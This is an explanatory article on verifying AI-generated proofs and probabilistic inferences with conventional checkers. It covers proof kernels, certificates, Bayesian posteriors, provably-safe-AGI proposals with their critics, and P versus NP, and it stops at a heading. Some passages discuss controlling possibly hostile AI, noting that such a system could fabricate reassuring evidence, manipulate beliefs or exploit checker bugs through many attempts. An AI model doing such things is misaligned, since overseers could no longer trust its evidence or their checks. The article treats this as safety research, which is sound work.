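# Checking machine-generated proofs and probabilistic inferences with non-AI software

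## What it means to check a proof or a probability

Proof checking means using a computer program to confirm that every step of a mathematical argument follows from fixed rules. Researchers have written such programs since the late 1960s, at first to check arguments that people had worked out. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and code, can now write these arguments too. Someone with no reason to trust the model can check its proof with one of these programs and rely on the program instead. The system that proposes the proof is called the generator, and the program that accepts or rejects it is called the checker.

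The same arrangement may extend to probabilities. A generator would propose how likely each of several explanations is, given some evidence, and conventional software would check the figures. This is harder than checking a proof, and an example with three explanations, small enough to work through on a pocket calculator, shows why.

### A proof in four steps

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise artificial language. Each statement must be an axiom (an assumption granted at the start) or follow from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice* (Harrison, 2008) gives the example of modus ponens, a typical rule that lets us conclude "q" from "p" and "p implies q". Mathematicians writing for journals skip routine steps and rely on the reader to fill them in, but a formal proof must include every step.

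For a small case, take the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 from Hales, in *Formal Proof*, an article in the same journal issue as Harrison's. Write S(n) for the next number after n. Four equations define everything the proof needs:

- 1 = S(0)
- 2 = S(1)
- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Only one kind of move is legal: replace part of an expression with something that one of these equations makes equal to it.

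| Line | Expression | Equation that permits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 + 1 | |
| 1 | 1 + S(0) | 1 = S(0) |
| 2 | S(1 + 0) | x + S(y) = S(x + y), with x = 1 and y = 0 |
| 3 | S(1) | x + 0 = x, with x = 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 = S(1) |

The checker can verify this proof without understanding what a number is. On line 1, it confirms that the second 1 has become S(0) and that nothing else has changed. On line 2, it puts 1 for x and 0 for y in the equation on the right, which gives 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0), and confirms that the two sides match lines 1 and 2 symbol by symbol. Line 3 replaces the 1 + 0 inside the brackets with 1, and line 4 replaces S(1) with 2.

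Suppose somebody tries to prove 1 + 1 = 1 by writing "1 + 0" on line 2 and citing the same equation. The substitution gives S(1 + 0), but the line has no S, so the checker rejects the proof. If the checker had accepted the line, the next step would have reduced 1 + 0 to 1 and completed the false proof.

The checker also rejects a proof that skips a step. Suppose someone goes straight from 1 + S(0) to S(1), again citing x + S(y) = S(x + y). The two expressions are equal, but that equation alone yields S(1 + 0), so the proof has a gap even though the claim is true.

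Real systems need only a few more rules than this toy system. HOL Light, the system Hales describes, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. One of the ten rules, the transitivity of equality (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), joins the lines of the table into the single statement 1 + 1 = 2.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program for writing formal statements and proofs. It checks them and often helps to construct them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are three of the best known. Harrison places such programs on a range from pure proof checkers, which require the user to supply both the statement and the whole proof, to automated theorem provers, which take only the statement and search for a proof.

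Most work happens in between, since writing out every primitive step by hand would be impractical. Hales notes that in HOL Light, a procedure takes an identity among large numbers and generates the steps that prove it. Lean users write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by cases", and the software expands each tactic into primitive steps.

Those steps then go to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks each one against the rules of the logic. HOL Light's kernel is fewer than 500 lines of code. According to Lean's reference manual, its kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The kernel rejects the faulty steps that the tactic produces, unless the kernel itself has a bug, as some kernels have had.

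The formal statement is the claim written in the proof assistant's language. It is separate from the proof, and a user can write any claim, including a false one. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, gives the example of 2 + 2 = 5. That statement is easy to define and name in Lean, but doing so proves nothing. Once someone supplies a proof, the kernel checks whether it establishes the statement as written. People have to judge whether the statement is the one its writer had in mind.

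The idea of a program that only checks proofs goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began developing the Automath system at Eindhoven in 1967. In *The design of Automath*, he described its checker as "just a careful reader of well-presented finished material", and he never claimed that it could find proofs. The main test was a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. According to TU Eindhoven's *About Automath*, the project finished checking the book despite the weak computers of the time and an almost complete lack of text-editing software.

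Automath treated a proof as an object. If a system stores its proofs in full, someone else can write a small independent program to check them again. This property is now called the de Bruijn criterion. But Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF of 1972, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte of memory, and the proofs filled it up.

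Milner's Edinburgh LCF system of 1975 performed each proof step but kept only the resulting theorem, to save memory. Its programming language prevented invalid proofs by giving theorems a special data type, whose values could be created only by the rules of inference. Whatever code a user wrote, any value of that type had therefore been proved. According to Paulson, the drawback is that a sceptic has no proof to check independently and has to trust the kernel, the code that implements those rules.

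Both lines are still in use. Isabelle, which Paulson began to build in 1986, descends from LCF. Automath inspired Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's calculus of constructions (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022, *Characteristics of de Bruijn’s early proof checker Automath*). An extension of that calculus is essentially the logic of both Rocq and Lean today, according to *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025). A stored proof is useful when the source is untrusted, because the recipient can check it with software of their own choosing.

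### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if every true claim has some proof that it would accept. The two are far from equally important here. Anyone who relies on a checker's acceptance needs soundness, and can live without completeness. (Soundness alone is cheap, admittedly: a program that rejects everything is perfectly sound.)

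Completeness is often impossible anyway. Harrison explains that first-order logic, the basic logic of "and", "not" and "for all", has rules that are both sound and complete. For statements about the whole numbers, any sound system of formal proof leaves some truths unproved. We therefore learn much less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The claim may be false, or it may be true but have a gap in this particular proof, like the hurried jump to S(1), or it may be true but impossible to prove in the system.

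Along with its answer, the generator supplies a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search that found it. A formal proof is one kind of certificate, and a counterexample is another. For example, the game of rock, paper, scissors is a counterexample to the claim that any operation ∘ satisfying x∘y = y∘x also satisfies (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z). Let x∘y be whichever of x and y wins. The order of the players makes no difference, so x∘y = y∘x, but (rock∘paper)∘scissors is scissors, while rock∘(paper∘scissors) is rock.

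*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used certificates of this kind in working out which of 4,694 such laws imply which others, about 22 million questions in all. A search through billions of small operation tables took 165 hours of processor time and found 524 that together refute more than 13 million of the implications. More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and they brought in proofs from various automated tools. Lean made this workable by checking the proofs, so nobody had to vouch for anyone else's.

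However, Lean directly checked only about 600,000 of the results, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from those. Those programs are therefore part of the project's trusted base, meaning all the software, hardware, axioms and definitions that must be right for an accepted result to be true.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a compiler researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the company Anthropic, to prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler works correctly. The model wrote a proof script, ran it through Rocq, used the error messages to revise it, and tried again, sometimes for hours without supervision. After about four days, Rocq had accepted 7,800 lines of proof; a comparable proof had earlier taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher gave advice in plain English at a few sticking points but wrote none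 of the proof. Relying on the result requires trusting Rocq's checker and the formal statement of what "correctly" means, but not Claude. For the purpose of choosing safeguards, Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive.

A non-AI checker applies fixed rules that a person can read, whereas a neural network's verdict comes from a large number of numerical weights adjusted by training. A language model that grades proofs may catch many errors, but it is not a checker in this sense. Because "non-AI" refers to how the checker works, a checker would still qualify if an AI system wrote its code, but somebody would have to make sure that the code was right.

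### A posterior over three hypotheses

Proofs deal in claims that are simply true or false. Much reasoning about the world ends in a probability instead, and the standard way to get there is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / Z.

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Their product is the hypothesis's unnormalized weight. The normalizing constant, Z, is the sum of these weights over all the hypotheses. Dividing each weight by Z makes them add up to 1 and gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

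Suppose a factory has three machines. Machine A makes 50 per cent of the parts, B makes 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. One per cent of A's parts are faulty, as are two per cent of B's and five per cent of C's. An inspector picks up a part and finds it is faulty. Which machine made it?

| Machine | Prior | Probability of a fault | Unnormalized weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.238 |
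| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.476 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.021 | 1.000 |

C is the most likely source, although it makes the fewest parts. The checker has to take these inputs as given, just as it does a formal statement. If C's true fault rate were 2%, B would be the most likely source, but a checker working from the table would still accept 0.476 for C.

If a generator has produced the table, a checker can confirm C's weight by multiplying 0.20 by 0.05, without using the other machines' rows. To confirm C's posterior, it also needs the sum of the weights, 0.021, which depends on every row. This difference matters when a row is missing. If a generator overlooks C, it might report 0.455 for A and 0.545 for B. Both of its weights are correct, as is their ratio of five to six, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Every test that uses only A and B will pass,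 but the answer is badly wrong because it omits the machine most likely to have made the part.

A partial list still gives an upper bound on a posterior. Weights are never negative, so A and B alone are enough to show that Z is at least 0.011, and hence that A's posterior is at most 0.005 / 0.011, or about 0.455. A sound checker could accept this bound without any information about C, but it could not accept a claim that the posterior equals 0.005 / 0.011.

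With three machines, the checker can easily add up the whole column, though this is as much work as computing the posterior from scratch. But the number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of components. If a machine has forty components, each either working or broken, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Computing the weight of one combination might take a few dozen multiplications, but computing the normalizing constant requires summing all 1.1 trillion weights, unless the structure of the problem offers a shortcut. Checking a formal proof requires no comparable computation, because the checker only has to examine the lines of the proof it is given, not other possible proofs.

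## What defenders and doubters of checking claim

Computer scientists have argued over machine-checked proofs since the 1970s. At first they argued about whether anyone could prove that a real program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, and whether the proof would be worth the labour. People had to write the proofs, which was slow work. Now that AI systems can write them, some researchers would use checked proofs to decide which programs a computer may run, or which actions an AI system may take. Others think a checker settles only the easy part of the question. A similar disagreement has developed over checking probabilistic inferences.

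### Trusting the checker instead of the generator

The most ambitious case for checking comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they assume that some of it will be hostile or in hostile hands. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful computers should refuse to run any program that lacks a proof that it meets safety requirements set by people. The argument goes roughly like this:

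1. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false statement in a sound logic.
2. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a small, simple program can check one.
3. The checker examines only the statement and the proof, so the generator's motives cannot affect the result.
4. Therefore we can rely on a proof from an AI system that we do not trust, as long as we control the checker and the statement.

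A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about a million strings of length 20 and a trillion of length 40. The checker reads only one of them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a very simple proof system whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark compares the search for a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the needle is hard to find but easy to recognize once found.

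In the same talk he reports how often AI systems, given only a specification, wrote code together with a valid proof that the code met it. They succeeded 27 per cent of the time in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. Nobody would want to run unchecked code with a 27 per cent success rate. If Tegmark is right, though, the failures cost only time, because the checker rejects them. (The 300-line checker is Metamath's. Anyone who applies his argument to Lean, Rust or Dafny has to ask how large and how reliable their own checkers are.)

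A soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a false proof, would defeat the argument for checking. The usual defence is a small kernel that people can read line by line, plus several independently written checkers, so that a false proof has to pass all of them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses both. Tegmark and Omohundro add the rule that an AI system may write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

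They also claim that provable safety is the only guaranteed way to control AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. A system could be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety is too long for any computer to write down, so a failed search for a proof does not show that the system is unsafe. Many security-minded readers find their practical argument stronger, which is that a hostile system can fabricate reassuring evidence and manipulate what people believe but cannot make an invalid proof valid.

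Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a neural network discover an algorithm and an AI system rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with its own proof. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to verify a large network directly, but they admit that rewriting everything it has learned might take an AGI, and that some researchers think waiting for one would be too late. They suggest starting with properties they consider easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

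### Stating the right claim

Even that property takes some work to specify. Somebody has to define what counts as getting in, and decide whether a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, saw a general problem here. Set out in steps, it is this:

1. What people want from a program starts as an informal idea, whereas a specification is formal.
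2. No formal proof can show that the specification matches the idea, because the idea is not a formal object.
3. A checked proof shows only that the program meets the specification.
4. Therefore somebody still has to judge, informally, whether the specification is the right one.

De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial. They added that specifications for working software are rarely short. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of a typical compiler or operating system filled volumes that nobody believed were complete.

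They also pointed out that a proof is useful only if the program and the specification are written independently. In practice, programmers change each in response to the other. When a program fails, they may adjust the specification to suit it, and the same misunderstanding can then end up in both, where no proof will expose it. This matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which people write the specifications but an AGI helps them make sure the specifications cover everything they want. If the same system also writes the program, the program and the specification are no longer independent.

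The main thesis of the 1979 paper was broader and has held up less well. De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues hear the proof, referees read it, and others find new proofs or use the result, which helps expose errors. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. The Japanese group conceded only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

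De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications would never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. They wrongly predicted that a real program fed to an automatic verifier would always come back "NOT VERIFIED". Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved its properties with enormous effort, and Rocq has since accepted Claude's compiler proof. A checker also catches invalid steps, however dull the proof, which is one of the jobs that De Millo and colleagues gave to the community.

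An unsigned summary of a 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, says that the paper contained excellent observations. It criticizes the paper for offering a choice between engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts wanted, though it acknowledges there were quite a few of them.

The point about specifications still holds. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits a 300-line program, comes back hours later, and finds a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". She now knows that the program meets its specification, but not how reliable it will be in use or what will happen outside the limits that the specification assumes. Worse, the message may make her careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because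 they expected every program to have a proof. De Millo and colleagues compare this to the Titanic, arguing that failures are worse when designers are more confident that a system cannot fail.

A checker can accept a proof thousands of lines long that gives nobody any insight. De Millo and colleagues quote Nicolas Bourbaki, the collective pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians, whose view was that a reader who has checked every step of a proof without grasping the ideas behind its construction has not understood it. They also cite Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "makes us wiser". Lack of understanding hardly matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's purposes, since they want assurance and can do without insight. It matters more to mathematicians, who often want to know why a theorem is true. Understanding also has a practical use, because someone who understands a proof is more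 likely to notice that the statement is odd, for example when the argument never uses one of its assumptions.

### From the program to the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He thought that De Millo and colleagues had confused genuine formal proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish, and that the social process merely helps to decide which sketches are sound. His own argument, in *Program verification*, would apply even if everyone read every proof:

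1. Proofs can give certainty about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is part of a physical machine, and our knowledge of physical machines rests on observation, which never gives certainty.
3. Program verification aims to guarantee how running programs will perform.
4. Therefore program verification cannot achieve its aim, even in theory.

Fetzer was criticizing a claim that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had actually made. Hoare had written that we can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. Taken literally, this is false, because a power cut can stop the program and we can't deduce that from the text.

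The article provoked many angry letters. One, *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that verification aims at an absolute guarantee, and so rejected the third step. Barwise's 1989 account of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports that Fetzer stood by that step as a description of what advocates of verification say or imply. Three other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that electronic circuits behave so much like their mathematical descriptions that the gap is negligible. They added that if the gap ruled out useful mathematics, it would rule out physical science too. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is also unsympathetic to Fetzer, and points to how well mathematics describes the physical world.

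The logician Barwise thought each side was partly right. A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of a computer, so it tells us about a real computer only as far as the model fits, which we usually learn by testing. Barwise called confusing the model with the computer the Fallacy of Identification. On this view, Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do, but wrong to treat this as fatal to program verification, because engineers calculate with imperfect models all the time. Barwise added that models of computers are better than most, since people built the computers and know how they work.

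That answer works well for computers, but much less well for biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, which would need a formal model of what the DNA might do to a human being. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

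Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. A more ordinary worry is that the physical synthesiser may differ from the one described in the proof. The proof would still be valid even if a manufacturer had fitted the wrong part or someone had tampered with the machine.

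Tegmark and Omohundro know about some of these difficulties. They start from the premise that people can model physical and social systems precisely, but their open research problems include how to bound the error from treating a physical system as a computation and how to build hardware that detects tampering. If those problems are unsolved, the precise models are still a hope. So even if the checker's verdict is as reliable as they say, the conclusion about the machine is much less certain.

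### Extending the arrangement to probabilities

One way to handle uncertainty about the world is to include it in the claim being proved. It may be impossible to prove that a drug is harmless, but perhaps one could prove that, given the evidence, the probability of harm is below one in a million. Tegmark and Omohundro call for research on formal proofs that a program has carried out a Bayesian inference correctly on specified data, and that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below set limits.

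Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, has described how such an inference might keep AI systems from causing harm. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, starts from the worry that today's training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit just as well. The system can then be confidently wrong. His alternative is to keep every plausible hypothesis in play, where "plausible" means having a high posterior probability. The argument has four steps:

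1. If the hypotheses include a correct one and the data are genuine, the correct hypothesis will be among the plausible ones.
2. If an action would cause serious harm, the correct hypothesis predicts that harm, so at least one plausible hypothesis predicts it.
3. Neural networks can learn to propose plausible hypotheses, and may be able to prove that none of them predicts serious harm.
4. Therefore, if there is such a proof, the action is safe to take.

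Suppose an AI system proposes to release a new pesticide, and three hypotheses about its effects have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two predict no harm, but the third predicts a 90 per cent chance of poisoning the water supply. A system that acted on the most likely hypothesis would release the pesticide. Bengio's test multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, and rejects the action if any product exceeds a threshold. The product for the third hypothesis is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so a threshold of 0.01 would block the release.

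Bengio would let the hypotheses be computer programs of any size, so that they are sure to include the correct explanation, or at least the best one people could conceive of. Shorter programs get higher priors. A program L bits long might have a prior proportional to 2 to the power of −L, so each extra bit halves the prior. Nobody could list all these programs, so he proposes amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to output approximate posteriors directly. He hopes that with more computing power the approximation will improve and the safety guarantee will approach an exact upper limit on the risk.

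Bengio would have the system infer even the meaning of "harm", by considering every plausible interpretation in light of all of human culture. He thinks a system could too easily learn the wrong lesson from examples that people have labelled as harmful. Inferring the meaning would relieve people of some of the burden that De Millo and colleagues described, but a conventional checker could not use an interpretation until somebody had put it into a formal language.

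Bengio describes two ways to carry out the last part of the test. In the weaker version, a network searches hard for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, and we are reassured if it finds none. We must still trust the generator, because the result depends on how well the network searches. In the stronger version, which Bengio attributes to his collaborator David Dalrymple, the network supplies a branch-and-bound certificate. It divides the hypotheses into groups and finds an upper limit on the probability of harm within each, splitting any group whose limit is too high and trying again. Groups with low enough limits need no further examination. A checker would then have to confirm that the groups cover all the hypotheses and that every limit is correct. Unlike the weaker version, this resembles proof checking, but it works only if someone can find good limits for very large groups.

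### Hypotheses that nobody proposed

Now suppose that the network in the pesticide example never thinks of the third hypothesis. The other two then have posteriors of about 0.67 and 0.33, neither predicts harm, and the action passes. It is the same mistake as leaving machine C out of the factory calculation, with worse consequences. The case against treating inference like proof builds on this:

1. Every posterior depends on the normalizing constant, and so on all the hypotheses.
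2. A generator shows the checker only the hypotheses that it has proposed.
3. A missing hypothesis may change the posterior of every other one, without making any of their weights wrong.
4. Therefore a checker that examines only the proposed hypotheses cannot certify a posterior.

Formal proofs have no such weakness, since a valid proof stays valid whatever other proofs people have failed to think of.

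Bengio acknowledges that a network's errors could be a problem for his own plan, and he distinguishes three kinds. The network might get the probabilities slightly wrong, which further training can correct. It might rate a bad hypothesis as plausible, which at worst makes the system too cautious. Or it might have a missing mode, meaning that it rates a hypothesis with high posterior probability as very unlikely. He considers this last error "the really serious danger" because it can make the system confidently wrong about harm.

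Drawing many hypotheses from the network is a weak test for missing ones, because the network draws hypotheses in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. If it gives a missing hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, a million draws have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Bengio therefore suggests also drawing from a second generator that explores more widely, and having the system consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have missed too. Both steps should make a missing mode less likely, but neither lets a checker rule one out.

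It is sometimes possible to certify a claim about a posterior. Once someone has fixed the list of hypotheses, their priors and the data, such a claim is ordinary mathematics and may have an ordinary proof, but the proof must account for the hypotheses that nobody examined one by one. In the factory example, the weights of A and B alone put A's posterior at no more than about 0.455. If someone could also prove, without looking at C or any other machine individually, that all the rest together weigh at most 0.010, A's posterior would be at least 0.005 / 0.021, or about 0.238. That range is wide, but a checker could certify it. Dalrymple's certificates would need something similar on a vastly larger scale.

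A fixed list of hypotheses may leave out the true one, and a shorter list is more likely to do so, though it is easier to certify. If a visitor brought the faulty part into the factory, a certificate covering machines A, B and C would not identify the source. Bengio avoids this problem by admitting every computer program as a hypothesis, but he then has infinitely many, and he concedes that the exact calculation is intractable.

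### Where they disagree

Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions.

- Is checking cheaper than finding? Tegmark's needle is a good picture of a search that ends in a short proof. De Millo and colleagues objected that even simple statements can have formal proofs of impossible length, and a checker has to read the whole thing. For a posterior, the check may cost as much as the original calculation.
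- Can a generator fool the checker? Tegmark and Omohundro's argument assumes a sound checker, but people write checkers and people make mistakes. A generator that makes millions of attempts may hit on a bug that no ordinary user would meet, whether or not anyone intended it to.
- Does the formal statement say what its authors meant? No proof can answer this. What matters is how often people get statements wrong, how often they notice, and whether an AI system that helps to write the statement makes errors harder to see.
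- Can a checker certify a posterior? The answer probably depends on the problem. Everything turns on whether somebody can limit the total weight of the hypotheses that nobody examined, and do it tightly enough to be useful.
- Does a checked inference tell us anything about the world? Barwise's answer was that it does if the model fits, and that we need evidence of the fit. With a posterior, we also need reason to accept the prior. Two people with different priors can each have a flawless calculation and still disagree about whether the pesticide is safe.

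## Why a proof is usually cheaper to check than to find

Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and De Millo and colleagues object that the proof may be impossibly long. Both points have a good deal of mathematics behind them, going back to the 1930s, when logicians wanted to know whether a machine could find proofs as well as check them.

### No program can decide what is provable

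Checking a formal proof is a mechanical computation, and in a simple system like the one used to prove 1 + 1 = 2, it always finishes, either at the first error or at the last line. A program can also search for a proof mechanically, by generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If not, the program will run forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether the next string will be a proof or no proof will ever appear.

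In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently that no cleverer program avoids this problem. Turing's paper, in a passage quoted by Yodaiken (2009), in *godels lost letter*, announces a proof that there is "no general process for determining whether a given formula" is provable. In modern terms, the argument runs:

1. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could write a program that asks for the verdict on itself and then does the opposite.
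2. For any program, we can write "this program eventually stops" as a formal statement.
3. If the program does stop, a step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a proof of the statement. If it never stops, a sound system contains no such proof.
4. A method for deciding provability would therefore also tell us which programs stop, which step 1 rules out.

The same result shows that some proofs must be very long, as De Millo and colleagues claimed. Suppose we could use the length of any provable statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every string up to that limit, which is impossible. So for any limit we can calculate, even 2 to the power of the statement's length, some provable statements have only longer proofs.

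### Gödel's question about short proofs

Nobody can use a proof that is too long to write down, so it makes sense to ask the easier question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always answer this question because there are only finitely many strings to try, but the number of strings can be huge. Even with only two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40.

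In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) wrote φ(n) for the number of steps a machine needs, in the worst case, to determine whether a formula has a proof of length n. He asked how slowly φ(n) could grow for the best possible machine, and could show that it grows at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², the machine would reduce the work from trying all N strings of length n to roughly log N or (log N)² steps. For binary strings of length 40, that means 40 or 1,600 steps, multiplied by some constant, instead of about a trillion.

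Gödel saw that the consequences would be enormous. A mathematician could pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Apart from the choice of axioms, machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Gödel thought it "entirely possible" that φ(n) grows this slowly. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989 and can be read as the first formulation of P versus NP, now the most famous open problem in computer science.

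### Sixteen assignments and a single pass

The problem is easiest to see with Boolean formulas, which combine variables that are either true or false. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives the formula below, which has four variables and eight clauses. The task is to choose values that make every clause true.

1. a or b or not c
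2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

If we leave out clause 8 for now, only two of the 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments to the four variables satisfy the remaining seven clauses, so an unlucky search could fail fourteen times before finding one. If a generator proposes a false, b true, c false and d true, the checker goes through the list once. Clauses 1 and 3 hold because b is true, clauses 2, 6 and 7 because a is false, and clauses 4 and 5 because d is true. This takes at most 21 look-ups, one for each entry in the seven clauses.

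With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, and a computer testing a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. If the formula has 400 clauses of three entries each, checking one assignment still takes at most 1,200 look-ups. (Programs called SAT solvers do far better than trying everything. They work out what each choice forces and learn from dead ends, and they can handle some formulas with thousands of variables.)

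Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT, and use it to define how hard other problems are. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate. The definition of NP does not require a certificate for a "no", and it does not cover counting problems, such as computing the sum behind a normalizing constant.

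A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, as Heule and colleagues note. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP.

Gödel's question is NP-complete too, and the argument is short:

1. If a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, the proof is a certificate, and a checker for a simple proof system can confirm it in polynomial time. The question is therefore in NP.
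2. Take any Boolean formula and write the formal statement "some assignment satisfies this formula".
3. If an assignment does, a proof can name it and work through the clauses, as in the example above. Its length grows only polynomially with the formula, so we can calculate in advance an n that is large enough.
4. If no assignment does, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it at any length.
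5. A program that quickly decided whether short proofs exist would therefore solve SAT quickly, and with it every question in NP.

The size of the question has to include n itself, rather than just the number of digits in n. Otherwise, merely reading the proof could take exponential time.

### The conjecture underneath

The gap between finding and checking short proofs depends on the conjecture that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method can find a proof of at most n symbols whenever one exists.

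Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, a report from a Polish broadcaster. The question was still open at the end of November 2026, when Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) described speculation that an AI system might settle it. Axios also pointed out that a proof of P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use. A program whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the input size runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be practical.

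*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes three results, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, each showing that a broad family of techniques cannot prove that P ≠ NP. It also reports that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June 2026 that nobody has a workable line of attack. He suggested that challengers first try to prove something much easier, that no program solves SAT in quadratic time, meaning time that grows only as the square of the formula's length. He said they would fail at that too.

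The gap between finding and checking may also be smaller than people have assumed. Many researchers accept the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which holds that solving SAT with three entries per clause takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a personal newsletter by Twyman, relays Claude's account of an AI-found algorithm that would refute the hypothesis. The algorithm would not settle P versus NP, and experts, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, were still reviewing the claim.

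An OpenAI model settled a number-theory problem that had been open for decades with an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green shortened the proof to five pages. 新智元 reports that the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said the existence of such proofs strongly suggests that P differs from NP. This is weak evidence, because it shows that people can overlook a short proof for a long time, while that conjecture is about every possible program, and a program found this proof.

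A proof that P = NP would not make a sound checker any less reliable. It would simply allow better generators.

### Certificates for primes

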